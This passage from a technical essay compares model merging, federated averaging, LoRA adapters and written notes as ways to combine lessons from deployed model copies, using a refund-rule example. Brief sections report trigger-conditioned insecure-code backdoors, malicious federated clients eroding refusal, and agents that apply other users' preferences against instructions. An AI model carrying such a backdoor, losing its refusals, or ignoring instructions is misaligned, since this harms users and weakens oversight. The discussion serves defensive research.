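A company that deploys copies of one model initially meets the first premise, that the fine-tuned models share a base model. The premise fails when the company upgrades to a new base model, because the old task vectors are differences from the old weights.

A task vector contains everything its copy learned, including side effects such as weaker refusal. The best evidence that a lesson can be separated from the rest comes from Yuan, Shi and colleagues, who found that the changes unique to one agent improved performance on that agent's tasks and hardly affected performance on the others. But only 6% to 48% of each agent's changes were unique to it, even though the agents had learned skills as different as coding and handling long texts. Two rules about the same decision would probably overlap more, but the experiment didn't include contradictory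 rules.

### Two refund rules

Suppose the copy of a model in deployment A learns to issue small refunds at once, and the copy in deployment B learns to ask a manager first. The base model refunds at once with probability p = 0.5, so its log-odds of doing so, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 0. Training raises the log-odds to +2 in A and lowers them to −2 in B. A's copy then refunds at once with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88, and B's copy with probability 0.12.

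If each update has the same effect everywhere and the effects add up, the average of the two copies has log-odds of ½(+2) + ½(−2) = 0 for refunding immediately. It therefore does so half the time in both deployments, and neither customer gets its rule. Changing the coefficients doesn't help, because the log-odds are 2λ_A − 2λ_B in both deployments, so making one customer's rule more likely makes the other's less likely. TIES would delete the smaller of two opposing changes, which could give both customers the same rule.

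The weak point in this example is the assumption that each update has the same effect everywhere. A's copy is never trained on requests from B, so its training loss is the same whether or not the new behavior also appears in B's deployment. Weight disentanglement would require the behavior to stay out of B's deployment, but nothing in the training favors that.

Some confinement can still happen by accident if the input says which deployment the model is in. A small model shows how. Let the log-odds of refunding be

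z = w + s·c·v

where c is +1 in deployment A and −1 in deployment B, and s measures how strongly the model's features distinguish the two. The weight w affects every request, while v makes the behavior depend on the deployment. Both start at zero. Gradient descent on A's data changes w and v in the ratio 1 to s, because those are the sizes of their effects on z. When A's copy reaches z = 2 in its own deployment, its log-odds in B's deployment are 2(1 − s²)/(1 + s²). B's training changes w by the same amount in the opposite direction, but it changes v in the same direction. In a merge, the changes to w therefore cancel and the changes to v add up.

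The table shows the probability of an immediate refund, which should be high in deployment A and low in B.

| s | A's copy, used in B | Average of both copies, used in A | Sum of both task vectors, used in A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

Merging can therefore produce the conditional rule, but only if the model already represents the two deployments very differently. That may be true of a hospital and a software team, but probably not of two online shops whose instructions differ by one line.

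Joint training is much less sensitive to s. The pooled data contain requests from both deployments with opposite answers, so the gradients on w cancel throughout training, and only v can reduce the loss. v grows until s·v = 2, which gives each customer the right rule with probability 0.88. This takes longer when s is small, but it works for any s above zero. At s = 0 the input doesn't identify the deployment, so no method can learn the rule.

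Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that whether a behavior stays confined to its context depends on how the model is trained. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reviews cases in which behavior learned in one context leaked broadly into others, and cases in which a training prompt describing the behavior reduced this leakage. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned to write insecure code only when the input contained a trigger, and the broader misbehavior that resulted also appeared only with the trigger. Training with a trigger normally includes ordinary examples without it, but a single deployment's records contain no such contrast. A company could add this contrast by including requests from outside the deployment, paired with the base model's own answers.

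### Clients with opposite preferences

The closest direct test of the refund problem comes from federated learning, where many clients train a shared model on their own data and send only weight updates to a central server. The server averages the updates and sends the result back to the clients, and this repeats for many rounds.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, trained a shared reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. They simulated 40 clients in four groups. Half the clients preferred elementary explanations and half preferred PhD-level ones, and within each half, some preferred humor and some didn't. Nothing in the input identified the client. The model was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 with LoRA adapters, trained for 200 rounds with five clients per round.

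They also tested groups of unequal size, with 30 clients preferring elementary explanations and 10 preferring PhD-level ones. The table shows how often each model picked the client's preferred answer, before and after ten more training steps on that client's data.

| Training | Equal groups, before | Equal groups, after | Unequal groups, before | Unequal groups, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
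| Pooled data | 50.45% | 52.15% | 59.85% | 60.50% |
| Federated averaging | 50.40% | 93.45% | 61.80% | 61.75% |
| Federated averaging, every group in each round | – | – | 54.95% | 92.35% |
| Separate model for each group | 92.20% | 91.45% | 92.10% | 91.50% |

With equal groups, the averaged model did no better than guessing, as in the refund example. Training one model on the pooled data didn't help either, because a model that can't identify the client can't satisfy two clients who want opposite things. The best possible score for such a model is 50% with equal groups and 62.5% with unequal ones, and federated averaging came close to both. The missing context therefore causes the failure, whether the models are averaged or trained jointly.

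When the groups were unequal in size, the model followed the majority's preference. Accuracy was 98% for clients who wanted elementary, humorous answers and about 10% for those who wanted the opposite on both counts. A merged model that serves many customers could fail the less typical ones this badly and still have an average score that looks acceptable.

The recovery after ten steps is the most encouraging result for averaging. Kim, Cho and colleagues explain that all clients must learn to detect the style of an answer, and that they disagree only about which style is better. Averaging keeps what the clients share and cancels the disagreement, which leaves a model that a few examples can shift toward either style. But each client again ends up with a separate model, so averaging prepared the model for local training and didn't replace that training.

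The gains were much smaller with real people. For 34 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, the score for ordinary federated averaging rose from 60.8% to 63.0% after 240 local steps. The score for a version that finds the groups automatically and balances them rose from 60.6% to 64.4%. These results come from one training run and differed widely between people.

Other federated studies report similar conflicts. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), methods with a single reward model tended to improve harmlessness but reduce helpfulness, while a reward model that also received information about the client handled both better. Lu and Lin (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models with Mixture-of-Experts*, found that conflicting data across clients made training unstable,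 and their remedy partly suppresses conflicting updates. This should help when the conflict is noise, but if it reflects a real difference between clients, suppressing it removes what the model learned from one of them.

### Merging repeatedly

Deployed copies keep learning, so a company would have to merge more than once. If it averages its current model equally with each new copy in turn, early lessons fade quickly. After twelve copies, the first makes up only 1/2,048 of the average. Keeping all the task vectors and averaging them afresh at each merge avoids this, but many methods for repeated merging assume the earlier copies are no longer available.

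*BACAM* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with four agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The merge began with an online shopping agent and added agents for using software tools, searching for information and doing household tasks in a text game. OPCM and NUFILT, two existing methods for merging models one at a time, are designed to keep each new update out of directions that matter to earlier lessons. The table shows success rates after all four agents were merged.

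| Model | Shopping | Tools | Search | Household tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.0% | 7.0% | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Specialist for each task | 78.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 98.6% |
| Task arithmetic, all at once | 32.0% | 2.0% | 20.8% | 66.4% |
| TIES, all at once | 38.4% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| OPCM, one at a time | 22.6% | 1.0% | 21.5% | 46.4% |
| NUFILT, one at a time | 10.0% | 1.0% | 20.5% | 36.4% |
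| BACAM, one at a time | 77.2% | 38.0% | 23.8% | 88.6% |

OPCM and NUFILT, which merge agents one at a time, lost most of the shopping skill. Merging one at a time is only part of the reason, since task arithmetic and TIES merged all four agents at once and also lost more than half of it. On tool use, every method except BACAM did worse than the base model. The agents had learned different skills, and there was no reason for these to conflict, so merging contradictory lessons could cause even larger losses.

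BACAM did far better because it trains the merge. It gives each weight a gate g between 0 and 1 and computes

θ_merged = θ_current + g·(θ_new − θ_current)

The candidate model then carries out tasks from every deployment. The new agent scores the candidate's choices on the new task, the current merged model scores them on the older tasks, and training adjusts the gates to fit both sets of scores. This is close to on-policy distillation, except that each weight must stay between its old and new values. Reducing practice from 20 episodes per task to one lowered the average success rate from 62.8% to 44.0%.

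BACAM needs example tasks and a working environment from every earlier deployment, though not the earlier agents themselves. Customers who refuse to share records may also refuse to provide these. Results also varied with the order of merging. Across four orders, the final average ranged from 56.0% to 62.8%, and shopping success varied by 20.4 points. *Merge before Forget* (2025) also warns that order can degrade the final model when adapters arrive one after another. A customer's results could therefore depend on when its copy was merged.

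### Refusal across many deployments

Averaging preserves any damage to refusal that copies fine-tuned on harmless data share, and they may share a lot. *DataShield* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognize harmful requests but makes it more compliant in general. If twelve copies all change in this way, averaging them reduces a lesson learned by only one copy to one twelfth of its strength but leaves the push toward compliance at full strength. This is an inference from experiments on single fine-tuned models, and it depends on how similar the damage is across copies.

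Federated training gives more direct evidence that a few unsafe copies can make the shared model unsafe, even when most copies are safe. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with federated averaging and tested it on a fixed set of harmful requests. Ordinary clients trained on real chatbot conversations, and malicious clients trained on harmful examples. A safety classifier scored the shared model 75.8 out of 100 when every client was ordinary, 20.8 when two in ten were malicious, and 7.7 when five in ten were.

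The ordinary data also affected the score. When Tao and colleagues used a different collection of chatbot conversations, the score was only 53.9 even with no malicious clients.

Their defense is a classifier that examines each client's LoRA update and reduces the influence of suspicious ones. When three in ten clients were malicious, its best version raised the score from 14.8 to 77.1, while established methods that filter out unusual updates reached at most about 21. But the classifier learns from labeled examples of safe and malicious updates, and deployed copies may lose their refusal behavior in ways those examples don't cover. SubSafe-Merge missed an unsafe specialist for a similar reason.

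Tao and colleagues explain that the classifier becomes less reliable over repeated rounds of merging because updates look different as training continues. Two of the three versions of their defense therefore stop revising their estimate of each client after the early rounds, so they could miss a deployment that starts out safe and picks up unsafe behavior months later. Testing the merged model with harmful requests after every round is more dependable and doesn't require access to customers' data.

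Some context-bound lessons are about safety. A copy that works for a security team may appropriately learn to explain how an attack works. If the merged model applies this lesson to every customer, it becomes less safe, even though each copy learned behavior that was appropriate for its own deployment.

### What merging offers

Merging still has practical advantages that joint training lacks. Customers can keep their raw records, which is why Song and Zheng list federated averaging among the uses of merging. This protection is incomplete because attackers can sometimes infer training data from weight updates, a risk that Tao and colleagues also mention. The copies can train at the same time without communicating. Redoing a merge also takes little compute. If a customer leaves, the company can drop that customer's task vector and add the rest again, as long as all the copies started from the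 original base model. If later copies started from an earlier merge, their starting point already contains the departed customer's lessons.

Training copies of a model separately and then merging them can give better results than joint training. In *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, Choi and Kim (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight model that handles images and text on 136 tasks. Their method measures which datasets push the weights in conflicting directions, groups the datasets accordingly, trains one copy on each group and averages the copies once. The merged model averaged 57.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 54.3 for joint training on the same amount of data.

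This result may not carry over to deployments. Choi and Kim had all the data in one place and chose how to split it, while a company has to accept the split its customers create. The merged model also fit its training data much worse than the jointly trained one, with a loss of 1.17 compared with 0.56 after one pass. Choi and Kim argue that staying close to the base model helped the merged model generalize to new benchmarks. But a company that trains on customers' corrections and wants its model to follow them would probably see the higher loss as a failure.

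Choi and Kim also prove that, near a common minimum, the averaged model's loss on the pooled data is no higher than the average of the copies' losses. The merged model in the refund example satisfies this guarantee but follows neither rule. Each copy has a loss of 0.13 in its own deployment and 2.13 in the other, for an average of 1.13. The merged model's loss is lower, at 0.69 in both deployments.

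### Keeping lessons in separate adapters

The simplest way to preserve contradictory lessons is to keep them separate. The company can keep one base model with a LoRA adapter for each deployment, and load the right adapter for each request. Wang and colleagues found that a set of adapters with a router kept nearly all of their customer service specialist's skill, while merging lost most of it.

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, studied how well adapters store facts. Several small adapters stored more facts than one large adapter with the same total number of weights when the right small adapter was always selected. When a practical router chose adapters by comparing the question's text with the stored documents, they sometimes did worse than a single adapter for everything. On questions about long stories, a single adapter for Llama-3.1-8B scored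 27.1 and the routed adapters scored 20.0.

Back and colleagues found that merging adapters itself reduced answer quality. They gave the model only the adapters that a question required and merged them with TIES. Quality fell steadily as the number of adapters rose from one to five. The adapters were for research papers, so the loss occurred without any contradictory rules.

Routing should be much easier for separate deployments, because the company knows which customer sent each request. It can select the adapter by account and avoid the errors that Back and colleagues measured. In the refund example, each customer would get its own rule with probability 0.88. But the customers would learn nothing from one another. A company could add one common adapter for lessons that should apply everywhere, but it would have to decide which lessons those are and test how the common adapter interacts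 with each of the others.

### Storing lessons as text

A company can also leave the weights unchanged and store lessons as written notes, which the model reads when they are relevant. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents could learn from ordinary feedback in this way and that the notes remained useful when another model read them. Written lessons can therefore be reused after a change of base model, unlike task vectors. They also leave the model's trained refusal intact, although a note can still contain harmful instructions.

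In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ShareMem, a system that shares procedures among all users' agents but keeps each user's preferences in a private store. For refunds, the shared procedure might tell the agent to look up the customer's approval rule, which would be in the private store. This gives the model the context that separate fine-tuning leaves out.

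Sharing procedures modestly improved agents' performance on a test of using websites, raising the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points for four models, compared with agents that had only their own user's notes. The gain disappeared when users already had notes about nearly all the websites in the test. Companies with many similar customers may therefore gain less from pooling lessons than they expect, at least for customers with long histories.

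Hu, Zhao and colleagues also tried sharing every user's preferences, labelled by user. This approach had lower average task success than ShareMem for all four models in a test of personal assistance. Some agents applied another user's preferences despite the labels and explicit instructions not to. Stating the context is therefore not always enough, and it is safer to prevent an agent from retrieving other customers' rules.

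Written notes also spread errors along with good advice. When Hu, Zhao and colleagues built the notes from agents' own attempts instead of human demonstrations, ShareMem lost 5.9 points, compared with 1.5 for agents that used only local notes. Reading notes takes computation on every request, but it lets the model use details that adapters store poorly. In a reading test by Back and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 70.2% of questions correctly when given the full text and 42.4% when the text was stored in a single adapter. Specific rules such as refund limits are probably better kept as text, while skills that take long practice may still need changes to the weights.
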